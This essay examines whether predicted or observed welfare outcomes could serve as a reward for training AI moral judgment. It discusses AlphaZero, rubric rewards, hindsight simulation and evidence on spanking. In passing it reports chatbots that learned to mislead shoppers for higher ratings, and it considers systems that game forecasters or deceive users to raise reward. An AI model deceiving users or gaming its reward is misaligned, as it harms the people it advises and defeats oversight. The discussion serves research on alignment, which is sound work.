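# Using predicted welfare outcomes to check consequentialist moral choices

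## What it would mean to check a moral choice by its result

An outcome check scores a moral choice by its effect on how well people's lives go. Someone observes, predicts or simulates how each option affects people, and the option that leaves them better off scores higher. The idea comes up in machine ethics, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to make computer systems behave acceptably towards people, and it draws on consequentialism, a much older family of moral theories. It has practical appeal because computers have learned very fast on tasks where a program can check their answers, such as chess and formal mathematics, but a system learning to make moral choices has no such check.

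### How a learner uses a verifier

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that earned higher rewards more likely. What the system learns therefore depends on where the reward comes from. In the convenient case, it comes from a verifier, a procedure that reliably determines whether an answer is right with little effort.

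Chess has a built-in way to check moves by their result, because its win condition settles who has won. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and had no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It played against itself, and the rules scored the final position of each game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. At every position, the program's neural network predicted the final result, and training reduced the squared difference between the prediction, v, and the actual result, z, written (z − v)². Training also pushed the network towards the moves favoured by a search through possible continuations. The win condition supplied all of the feedback. After four hours the program was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess engine, and the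 finished version lost none of the 100 games in a match against it.

A computer can check a formal proof in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a core program, the kernel, can verify step by step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system trained on about 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement by applying tactics, small programs that move a proof forward by a step. It receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher, and an attempt ends when the kernel accepts a proof or time runs out. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Even mistranslated problems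 were useful for training, because each was still a definite statement, and the kernel could still correctly check a proof or disproof of it.

Developers now train language models in the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists the fields where this works: mathematics, computer code that has to pass tests, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games. The only failure it allows for is an answer that passes the check without being right, such as code that exploits a gap in the tests. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* offers the rule of thumb that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei also gives an example that is hard to verify. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

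### What stands in for a verifier in ethics

Moral questions are missing from the textbook's list because, as Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) explain in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, people dispute the values at stake, and whether an action counts as correct varies with the person judging it, the time and the context. Researchers often work around this by collecting human answers and treating them as correct. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compare the model's judgment with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' votes or expert opinion. They object that where reasonable people can reasonably disagree, there is often no single correct answer to compare with. I would add that a reference answer in ethics records what somebody thought, whereas Lean's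 kernel checks the proof itself.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) shows the difference inside a single training setup. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's answer symbolically with the known solution and gives a reward of +2.5 for a match and −1 for anything else. For a moral problem, the model under training also judges the answer against a set of written criteria, and the reward depends on how strongly it favours "yes, this satisfies them". A confident yes gets +2.5, a likely violation −1, and an uncertain verdict −0.5. The learning algorithm uses both rewards in the same way, but only the mathematical one measures whether the answer is correct.

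Three substitutes are common, and they are often combined. People can rate answers, and a model can learn to predict their ratings. A language model can judge the answers itself. Or experts can write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should and should not contain, and have a model check each answer against it.

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to calculate the reward. Their dilemmas came from MoReBench, a test in which each case has its own weighted, human-written criteria. The reward was the weighted share of good criteria an answer met, minus the weighted share of bad ones it triggered, giving a number between −1 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 normally judges whether an answer meets each criterion, but running it throughout training costs too much, so the researchers trained a small model to imitate it. The small model's judgments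 matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on everyday dilemmas and 69% of the time on dilemmas that call for reasoning within a named moral theory.

Training with this reward raised scores. The best of five algorithms took one model from 0.37 to 0.67 on the everyday dilemmas and another from 0.44 to 0.69. The researchers had expected an algorithm that preserves a variety of good answers to do better on moral questions, but found no such advantage. In the six cases they plotted, high-scoring moral answers were closer together in meaning than high-scoring answers to mathematics problems. In one dilemma, a brand had offered a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for praising a poor dress. Six answers from three differently trained versions of a model all gave much the same advice, which was to write an honest but constructive review and speak privately with the brand. That may be good advice,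 but the clustering could come from the rubric and its judge as easily as from ethics, and the procedure did not measure what happens to the blogger or the readers.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) describe an experiment at Google DeepMind that trained a small language model on its own judgments of moral arguments. The model argued each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels from five ethical standpoints. It wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs for quality of argument, and its overall preferences became the reward. The researchers hoped that a model that argues better would also judge better. The model was a reasonably good judge of human-written arguments, agreeing with human raters 78.5% of the time when it reached a stable preference.

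| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

So the model became steadier, but its judgment did not improve. The experiment covers one small model and one training run per setup, though the same pattern appeared in two variants of the training. It also shows a limit of formal checking. The researchers used a logic solver to confirm that each dilemma was real, meaning that a person could fulfil either duty but never both, but the solver could not determine which duty should take priority.

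### The check in three parts

An outcome check would instead base the reward on the results of a choice. It rests on consequentialism, the view that the rightness of a choice depends only on how good its consequences are. This view leaves open what makes consequences good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* notes that a broad definition would include even a theory that judges acts by how many goats they add to Texas. The proposal here judges consequences by welfare, or wellbeing, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, satisfied desires or a longer list of goods.

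Scoring a choice this way takes a forecast of what each option causes, a measure of welfare, and a rule for adding welfare across people and time. In one line:

score(a) = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ weight(i,t) × welfare(i,t) | a ]

Here a is the option under consideration, i runs over the people it affects, and t runs over periods, such as years. Welfare(i,t) is how well person i's life goes in period t, and weight(i,t) is how much that welfare counts. The two Σ signs add these weighted values over all people and all periods. E is the expected total given a, which is found by multiplying the total for each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if one chooses a, then adding the results. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives a simple example. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives saves 100 lives in expectation, so it is better than a 50% chance of saving 150, which saves 75 in expectation.

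Suppose Ana must decide whether her father Bruno should move in with her or into a care home. Only Ana's and Bruno's welfare over two years counts. Each person's welfare gets a score from 0 to 10 for each year, and every score has a weight of 1. Ana thinks there is a 70% chance that living together would go well.

| What happens | Ana, per year | Bruno, per year | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
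| Care home | 7 | 5 | 24 |
| Moves in, goes well (70%) | 6 | 8 | 28 |
| Moves in, goes badly (30%) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Moving in scores 0.7 × 28 + 0.3 × 16 = 24.4, against 24 for the care home, so the check favours moving in. The margin is deliberately thin to show that changing any one part can reverse the verdict. If the chance of success is 65% instead of 70%, moving in scores 23.8. If the chance stays at 70% but the measure gives Bruno's good years a 7 instead of an 8, it scores 23. If both keep their original values but Ana counts her own years for a fifth more than her father's, as a morality that permits some partiality might allow, the care home wins by 26.8 to 26.44.

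The choice of weights depends heavily on moral theory. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, count everyone's welfare equally. Prioritarians give more weight to people who are worse off, so the weight depends on the level of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even when an unweighted sum of welfare is the same for both. Others reject this kind of adding altogether. They hold that preventing mild headaches, however many, could never outweigh saving one life. No fixed set of positive weights gives that result, because the total for preventing enough headaches would always exceed the value of saving the life.

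If Bruno moves in and it goes badly, the observed total is 16. Consequentialists disagree about whether Ana then chose wrongly, since some judge a choice by its actual results and others by the results she could expect. The expected result is the useful one for training, and a learner can estimate it from many individual results. AlphaZero's v estimates the expected score and is learned from games that each had one outcome. Results from a thousand similar households would therefore be much better evidence about Ana's choice than one unhappy household.

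A system trained on the formula wouldn't have to calculate it before every act, either. Most consequentialists use their theory as the standard for which acts are right, but advise people to live by ordinary rules, such as keeping promises, because people so often go wrong when they try to calculate. A trained system could also come to follow such rules if doing so scores well.

*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that reinforcement learning is already a crude form of utilitarianism because it maximizes reward. This confuses maximizing reward with maximizing welfare, which are related only if a designer puts welfare into the reward. AlphaProof's reward, for example, counts proof steps and has no connection with anyone's pleasure.

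### What a win condition provides

Checkmate works as a teacher because of five properties, and a welfare score would need some version of each.

Both players accept the rule before a game starts, so the loser has no grounds for appeal. For welfare, people would have to agree on how to measure it and which weights to use.

A game's result can be attributed to the players' moves because nothing else affects it. A single defeat does not reveal which of forty moves was the mistake, but a learner can sort good moves from bad over many games. Bruno's health, however, might fail wherever he lives, so crediting or blaming Ana's decision requires knowing how the same two years would have gone under the other option.

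A game's result arrives within hours, or within moments when a computer plays itself, so the learner can use it in its next round of training. Wei wants verification to take seconds. Ana's result takes two years, and the effects of many choices outlast the people who made them.

Checkmate is a complete test of victory in chess because winning consists in checkmate. A welfare score is a complete test of a moral choice only if nothing besides welfare affects whether the choice is right and the score counts all the welfare at stake.

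AlphaZero also could not alter the check on its play, because it could not rewrite the rules of chess. A system that earns reward from people's reports about their lives might be able to change the reports without improving the lives. In a milder case, the judge in the DeepMind experiment shared its internal parameters with the learner, so it changed as the learner trained. After training, the judge failed to reach a stable preference on 47.3% of pairs of human-written arguments, up from 33.5%. Wei's list of what makes a task trainable includes agreement, speed, checking many answers at once, low noise and ranking answers by quality, but not protecting the check from the learner.

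People take three positions on the proposal, depending on how much of this they think welfare can supply. Supporters hold that welfare outcomes, even predicted ones, would give moral learning a grounded reward, meaning one based on what happens to people instead of a judge's opinion of an argument. Critics who separate facts from values answer that results can expose a bad forecast but cannot show that the effects were good or that the weights were fair. Critics of welfare scoring itself hold that it leaves out part of morality, including side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person even when breaking them would have better results.

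## The case for letting welfare outcomes score moral choices

The case starts from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an AI model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters usually score an answer as soon as they have read it. But the value of advice depends on what happens to the person who takes it, which nobody knows yet, so raters have to rely on the consequences they expect. This kind of rating is called foresight feedback. Good advice raises the score, but so does anything that makes the rater too optimistic.

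Supporters of an outcome check would score the consequences instead. Their argument has four steps:

1. People who rate a choice before its results are in reward what sounds good to them.
2. The results do not depend on what the raters expected.
3. Scoring by results can therefore correct a learner even where its raters are wrong.
4. With enough results to learn from, the learner could come to judge such choices better than its teachers do.

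Decent evidence supports the first step. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that language models endorse users' questionable accounts of a situation far more often than people do. In later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering models left users less inclined to help others and more dependent on the system. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily follow personal advice from AI, but that their wellbeing does not improve.

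The second step needs a small correction, because expectations can affect results when the rater also has to live with the choice. If Ana is sure that things will go well when Bruno moves in, she may be more patient with him, which may make things go better. The argument still holds as long as wishful thinking cannot guarantee a good result.

Chess makes the fourth step plausible. AlphaZero surpassed human players because it learned from the results of its games, which were determined by the rules. If it had learned from grandmasters' ratings of its moves, it would have learned to play moves that grandmasters admire. But in ethics, the step works only if judging better means picking the choices that leave people better off, which is the consequentialist premise. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the first three steps and still deny the fourth.

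### Grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a general version of this argument, without applying it to ethics. Silver is the first author of the AlphaZero paper. Sutton wrote an influential 2019 essay that, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, traced the biggest advances in AI to machines that improve themselves with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge. Silver and Sutton extend that idea to the reward.

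They call an expert's advance rating "human prejudgement" and argue that it limits what a system can learn, because the system cannot discover strategies that its raters underrate. A grounded reward comes from the environment after the system acts. A health assistant's reward could come from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor's from exam results, and that of a system for reducing global warming from measured carbon dioxide levels.

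Human opinion still counts if people give it after experiencing the outcome. Unlike an expert's opinion of a cake recipe, a report from someone who has eaten the cake is grounded in how it tasted. This matters for welfare because an obvious way to find out how people's lives are going is to ask them.

Silver and Sutton also give a historical argument. A system that learned to reason from the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world, which a system that only imitates its teachers cannot do. A supporter of the outcome check can argue similarly about morals. A system that learned from respectable opinion in a slave-owning society would have learned that slavery was acceptable, while a record of how enslaved people's lives went would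 have been evidence against it. The parallel isn't exact, because the record counts against slavery only for someone who already gives weight to enslaved people's welfare.

A single signal rarely makes a good goal. The essay lists many candidates, including pleasure, pain and health, but also profit, sales and likes. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward with two levels. At the lower level, a neural network draws on the system's interactions with the user and the environment to combine measured signals into one number, which the system learns to raise by trial and error. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, the user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and the training process uses those reports to adjust the network, so a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of learning. If the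 network gives step counts so much weight that the user ends up limping, the user can complain, and the network learns to give less weight to steps and more to pain.

In ethics, the scheme would let people correct the welfare measure instead of rating every moral verdict. That is attractive, but the corrections are still human opinions, and their quality depends on when people give them. If Ana reports her satisfaction during the first hopeful week, she is still judging before she knows how things will turn out, as she would be if she rated the verdict itself. The feedback also comes only from the user, so Bruno's unhappiness affects the reward only if one of the signals records it or if it bothers Ana.

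Silver and Sutton do not test the scheme. They concede that people have fewer chances to step in when systems act on their own for long periods, and that adjusting the reward does not guarantee perfect alignment. They hope people can often correct a bad reward step by step before the harm becomes serious, much as people change the targets they set for each other when someone games them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that a capable system could raise its ratings by deceiving the user.

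### Feedback from people whose interests a norm neglects

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton argued that results already correct moral norms, at least some of the time. He wanted to show that moral claims can be true as a matter of fact, and that such facts can affect what people come to believe. On his account, something real is independent of what anyone thinks about it, and people interact with it in ways that shape their thoughts and actions, which he calls feedback. In one of his examples, a roof with rafters too thin for the snow collapses regardless of what the builder believed.

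What is good for a person can work the same way. Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and the milk makes him feel worse. He then sees a familiar 7-Up sign, drinks several bottles and feels much better the next day. After a few similar trips, he wants clear drinks whenever he feels ill abroad, though he may never learn why they help. His wants have moved closer to his interests. Railton explains those interests in terms of what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want.

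Railton then extends the idea to societies. In his theory, a norm is right to the degree that fully informed people who counted everyone's interests equally would rationally approve of it. When a norm neglects a group's interests, that group has a potential for discontent. This may show up as alienation, low morale or weaker obedience to authority, even while everyone, including the group, believes the society is just. If the group can organize, it presses others to take its interests into account. Railton's examples include rebellions against feudal estates and movements for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining. He concludes that history can provide "something like experimental evidence" about which practices serve people's interests.

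This supports an outcome check, because the pressure could correct norms that respectable people of the day approved of. Railton's theory also predicts where moral opinion is most trustworthy. Almost anyone can steal or be stolen from, so the feedback is strong, and societies settle on rules against theft early. Slavery and caste involve large differences in power, so the feedback is weaker, and Railton expects norms about them to improve later and less reliably. A system that learned from prevailing moral opinion would be most likely to go wrong in those areas.

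Railton claims much less than steady moral progress. Plantation slavery in the New World appeared late in history and lasted for centuries. Repression can keep a group from protesting, upbringing can keep it from recognizing its own interests, and children and future generations cannot organize at all. Critics have replied that one can explain the unrest better without moral facts. This objection is a problem for Railton's realism but hardly for the outcome check, which needs only a causal link between neglecting people and their lives going worse. A supporter could even present the check as a repair to Railton's mechanism. Unrest reveals low welfare only where people can make trouble, whereas a survey or forecast could also count people too weak or scattered to protest.

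### Observed, predicted and simulated outcomes

An engineer who accepts the argument still has to decide where the reward comes from. Suppose a language model advises Ana on whether Bruno should move in.

One design uses observed outcomes. The developers wait two years, ask Ana and Bruno how they are, and turn their answers into a reward. This is a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense. It reflects what happened, but it comes late, and each household provides evidence only about the option it took.

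A second model could provide the reward without the two-year wait by forecasting how those years would go under each option. Silver and Sutton suggest something close to this when they describe a world model, which predicts the consequences of an action. It might forecast how a user's heart rate and sleep would change after the system recommends a gym or a health podcast. This allows both options to be scored immediately, but the learner is then trained on forecasts rather than outcomes, and can earn reward by exploiting any mistake the forecaster makes consistently. AlphaZero's network also predicted results, but training on finished games kept correcting its predictions. A welfare forecaster would need a similar correction, such as training on events whose outcomes are already known.

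In the remaining design, a world model writes out what plausibly happens after Ana follows the advice, and a rater, either a person or another language model, reads this before scoring the advice. The rater gives hindsight feedback on a simulated outcome, so the rater doesn't have to predict anything and the simulator doesn't have to reduce two people's lives to a number. This prevents raters' bad forecasts from affecting the score, but raters can still disagree because their scores depend on their values.

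### How hindsight simulation works

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built and tested a system of this last kind, which they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They divide an exchange into a conversation, which ends at time k, and a later period in which the user acts. The user's utility is what the user gets out of the later period:

U = Σₜ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), for t from k to k + N

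Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does, θ stands for the user's preferences, and r is the gain at that moment. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later gains count for less, and N is how far ahead the sum runs. When the conversation ends, the user does not know the exact state of the world, so an estimate of U has to average over the possible states. The two values that Liang and colleagues define differ in whose probabilities they use:

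foresight value = E[ U ], with the state drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[ U ], with the state drawn from the world model's beliefs

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only set in the shop almost certainly lacks it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot claims that the set has 8K, the customer is 90% sure of it and buys. Foresight feedback uses the customer's estimate, so it values the purchase at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0, so foresight feedback rewards the lie. A world model that gives the set a 5% chance of having 8K would instead value the deceived customer's purchase at 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.9, so honesty would score higher.

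In the second calculation, the conversation still affects what the customer buys, but it must not change the simulated facts. If the world model's input included the chatbot's claim, the model might describe a delighted customer watching films in 8K, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for lying. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. They argue that even an inaccurate world model then gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead, since nothing the chatbot writes can influence the errors. They are right about deception, but a consistent error can still teach the chatbot to give bad advice. If the world model always described large televisions as a joy to own, the chatbot would learn to recommend them.

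Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from ending the simulation after N steps. When one compares two ways of advising, the error is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest gain − lowest gain) / (1 − γ)

With monthly steps, γ = 0.9 and gains between 0 and 1, ignoring all later months (N = 0) allows an error of up to 9, while looking two years ahead (N = 24) cuts this to about 0.72. The guarantee depends on giving distant gains very little weight. That is reasonable when choosing a television, but it is a serious moral assumption when the gains go to other people or later generations.

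### The shopping experiment

The main experiments took place in a simulated shop. Each case offered three products of the same type, each with a price and eight features, and the product description could present a feature as available, present it as missing or leave it unspecified. The chatbot had the full descriptions, but the customer had to ask. The customer needed one particular feature and, in many cases, wanted to pay as little as possible. The researchers scored each decision by a simple utility function:

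- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement
- for a suitable product, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

In one of their examples, the customer needs a television that plays 3D films. Two sets, priced at $1,807 and $1,475, can do this, but the description of a third, at $953, doesn't specify whether it can. Buying the $1,475 set scores 1, and buying the $1,807 set scores 1,475 ÷ 1,807, or about 0.82. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that all three sets played 3D films, and the customer chose the cheapest. A chatbot trained with hindsight pointed out the gap in the description and steered the customer to the $1,475 set.

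During training, a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, replaced the human raters. It played a customer who talks to the chatbots of two shops, decides what to buy and then picks the shop with the better service. For ordinary RLHF, it picked straight after the conversations. For "partial hindsight", it first found out whether its purchase met the customer's requirement. The same model generated the simulated outcomes. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons in this setting and another 10,000 in each of two others, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and used them to train two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. To check whether Llama-3.1-70B behaved like a person, they gave ten of the scenarios to 30 people each. Its preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though,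 and customers with a stated requirement are easier to predict than most people.

In simulation, pleasing customers was very different from helping them. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback scored 0.97 for satisfaction but −0.71 for true utility, and most of its customers bought the wrong thing. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. When the small model itself served as the world model, its simulations were less accurate, but true utility was still 0.12, so a rough simulator was good enough for this task.

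Next, 200 people in the United States tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, 100 per version. Each participant shopped in one of ten scenarios, asked about the required feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is how often buyers regretted the purchase.

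| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who had only the first row would see no reason to prefer either chatbot. The first rating had no significant correlation with true utility among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. It did have one among people who used the other chatbot, presumably because customers who get honest answers know better what they are buying.

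These are large differences, and this time real people gave the ratings. But the participants spent about five minutes each on products they would never own, the researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance, and hindsight meant learning whether a product had a certain feature. So the study is good evidence that hindsight training can make a chatbot more honest about products, but only weak evidence that a simulator can foresee how someone's life will go. The honesty carried over somewhat to other tasks. After training only on the shop task, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on one set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while with ordinary RLHF it was 0.43.

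Liang and colleagues also report a failure by a chatbot trained with partial hindsight. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $950 and $770. The chatbot presented the $950 machine as the only suitable one. The customer bought it and had nothing to complain about, because the racks did adjust. With partial hindsight, the rater sees how the chosen option turned out but learns nothing about the alternatives, so training may never penalize this kind of omission.

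### From televisions to moral choices

Shopping advice is very different from a moral choice. Only the customer's interests count, and the researchers decided what those interests were. Checking whether a product meets the requirement takes seconds with a list. Ana's decision affects two people whose interests partly conflict. Bruno's future happiness can't be looked up, so a simulator would have to make up two years of family life. Even with a perfect simulation, the rater would have to decide how to weigh Ana's exhaustion against Bruno's company.

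It also becomes harder to keep the conversation out of the simulation. Nothing a chatbot writes can change a television's resolution, but a conversation might make Ana more patient or relieve her guilt, and both would affect how the two years go. The simulator would need to reflect these effects on Ana while ignoring whatever the chatbot claimed about Bruno. The definitions allow for this in principle, because the user's state of mind can influence what the user does. But separating the two, which is easy for a single purchase, is difficult over two years of daily care. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages, and that people can value the same outcome differently.

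The improvement in honesty is more relevant to ethics. The stand-in customers chose the shop that had served them better, without being asked which chatbot was more truthful. Truthfulness still improved, because false claims led to bad purchases. Misleading a customer is a small moral wrong, so training on outcomes improved the model's moral behavior in one respect. But as the dishwasher example shows, it may not correct a false statement that leaves the customer content.

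### Calls to train for long-term wellbeing

In 2026 two groups called for training on the longer-term effects of AI advice. In August, Anderson and colleagues proposed that providers offer at least one widely available mode optimized and evaluated for the user's long-term wellbeing. People would have to opt in, and ordinary training would continue for tasks such as coding and summarizing, where users can judge an answer immediately. Users of this mode could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The system would have to explain its disagreements, and users could always overrule it.

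One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting reply is that the other person is probably just busy. Giving that reply once may be fine, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, and rating each reply separately misses that harm.

Anderson and colleagues compare training signals by the effort they require. The easiest is scoring each reply for habits that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping a user live with uncertainty or consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to show that these habits lead to outcomes people care about. The hardest is comparing whole conversations by how things turned out, for example by preferring those that led to less regret. This avoids working out which reply made the difference, but requires collecting outcomes over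 time.

A value model, which predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from what has happened so far, falls between these two in cost. Suppose it first predicts that a user's wellbeing will be 5 out of 10, changes this to 6 after one reply and to 4 after the next, and the user later reports a 7. If each change counts as a reward, the rewards are +1, −2 and +3. They add up to 2, the final report minus the first prediction, because the predictions in between cancel out. A technique called potential-based shaping relies on this cancellation to provide frequent rewards without changing which behaviour is best overall. Anderson and colleagues point out that shaping helps to assign credit but does not specify the long-term goal. It also needs the final report, because if nobody follows up with the user, the system learns only to raise the predicted score.

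Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that such reports are hard to get. The outcomes that matter come late and are hard to observe at scale, and feedback becomes sparse and noisy over longer periods, so training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. They suggest voluntary follow-ups after days or weeks, which developers would first use for evaluation, and for training only after researchers had validated them. Some object that this would be too noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues answer that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits the effects. This is a good reason to try something else, but it does not show that noisy follow-ups would produce a better model.

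In November, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) made a similar appeal in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They define "alignment myopia" as training on what users prefer in the moment with too little attention to later consequences. They review effects on thinking, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and control. Ehsan and colleagues, whom they cite, studied cancer specialists' use of AI for a year and found early productivity gains alongside a gradual loss of expertise. A satisfaction survey in the first month would probably have recorded only the gains.

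Denton and colleagues use recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video platforms, to warn that looking further ahead doesn't help much if the measure has little to do with welfare. These systems began by optimizing for clicks and likes, and many later switched to longer-term measures. The new measures mostly tracked whether users stayed engaged and kept coming back, which can happen because a service is good for them or because they are addicted to it.

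They want "long-horizon alignment", in which developers balance immediate usefulness against effects that build up over months and years. They do not offer a training method, and they admit that the evidence to support one is hard to get. Diary studies and surveys that follow the same people over time are difficult to run at scale. Many other things also affect people's lives, so it is hard to trace a change to a particular behaviour of the model. Developers also tend to get such findings after they have built the model, and the findings rarely influence how they train it.

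Denton and colleagues also reject replacing immediate preferences with a single fixed conception of welfare, because standards of wellbeing differ between cultures and what benefits one user may harm others. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimizing, over what period, by which values, and how they distribute the benefits and harms. These choices correspond to the welfare measure and the weights in the scoring formula.

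## The view that outcomes test only the factual part of a moral judgment

Critics who separate facts from values point out that moral judgments often combine a forecast with a principle. Evidence can refute only the forecast, because the principle makes no prediction.

Consider a parent who says that hitting children is right because it makes them better adults. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Forecast: hitting children makes them better adults.
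2. Principle: it is right to treat children in whatever way makes them better adults.
3. Conclusion: hitting children is right.

Even the forecast contains a value judgment, since "better" could mean kinder, healthier or more obedient. Once the parent picks a meaning, researchers can look for the effect.

### What the evidence on hitting children can settle

The best-known evidence on spanking is a 2016 meta-analysis by Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor, which pooled results from 75 studies of 160,927 children. According to Gershoff, Goodman and colleagues (2018), in *The Strength of the Causal Evidence Against Physical Punishment of Children*, the meta-analysis's 111 results averaged 0.33 standard deviations (a measure of how much children differ from one another) in the direction of harm. If outcomes follow a bell curve, this means that the average child whose parents spank does worse than about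 63% of other children. All but one of the 79 statistically significant results pointed to harm, such as more aggression or worse mental health.

These are mostly correlations, and difficult children may get hit more. Researchers can't ethically assign parents to hit their children, so the next best evidence comes from following families over time. *Physical punishment and child outcomes* (Heilmann, Mehay and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 69 studies that did this and took account of how the children were doing at the start. Many studies shared data, so the reviewers counted each dataset once per outcome, which left 64 results. Physical punishment predicted worse outcomes in 38 of them and no significant difference in 15, and the other 11 were mixed. No study found an overall benefit. Nearly all of the research came from the United States.

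Researchers still dispute the size of the harm. *Resolving the Contradictory Conclusions from Three Reviews of Controlled Longitudinal Studies* (Larzelere, Gunnoe and colleagues, 2024) pooled 47 studies with 12,727 participants. It found that spanking explained less than 1% of the variation in outcomes after controlling for earlier behaviour, according to Dolan's *Does spanking harm child development?* (2024). For aggression and defiance, one statistical method showed a slight harm (0.64% of the variation) and another a slight benefit (under 0.1%). The two sides' estimates are closer than they seem, because an effect of 0.33 SD explains only about 2.7% of the variation when the groups are of equal size.

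Larzelere and colleagues also defend limited spanking, meaning two open-handed swats when a child aged 2 to 6 refuses a time-out. The experimental evidence for this comes from four trials from 1981 to 1990, with 68 mother-child pairs in total. Atkinson and colleagues reanalysed these trials and found that spanking had no significant advantage over the alternatives (Dolan 2026, *Researchers find major flaws in the historical clinical trials*).

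The parent's claim was about adults, though, and the evidence on adults is thinner. *Associations of Harsh Physical Punishment and Child Maltreatment in Childhood* notes that most studies of antisocial behaviour stop at childhood or adolescence. A 2025 analysis by Cuartas and colleagues, summarized by NYU Steinhardt, did include some adult outcomes. Across 92 low- and middle-income countries, it linked physical punishment to worse results on 16 of 19 outcomes, including violence against a partner in adulthood, and found no benefits.

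The serious disagreement is over whether occasional spanking does some harm or almost none, and nobody has good evidence for the parent's forecast that it makes people better adults. An outcome check could therefore reasonably give the parent's argument a lower score.

This doesn't yet show that the conclusion is false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The parent could fall back on the claim that naughty children deserve to be hit, which involves no prediction about outcomes. Opponents of hitting can do the same. In *Physical punishment of children*, a BMJ editorial, Heilmann, Holland and colleagues (2026) call for a ban because hitting harms children and because children have a human right to protection from violence. The argument from rights would be unaffected if Larzelere were right about the harm.

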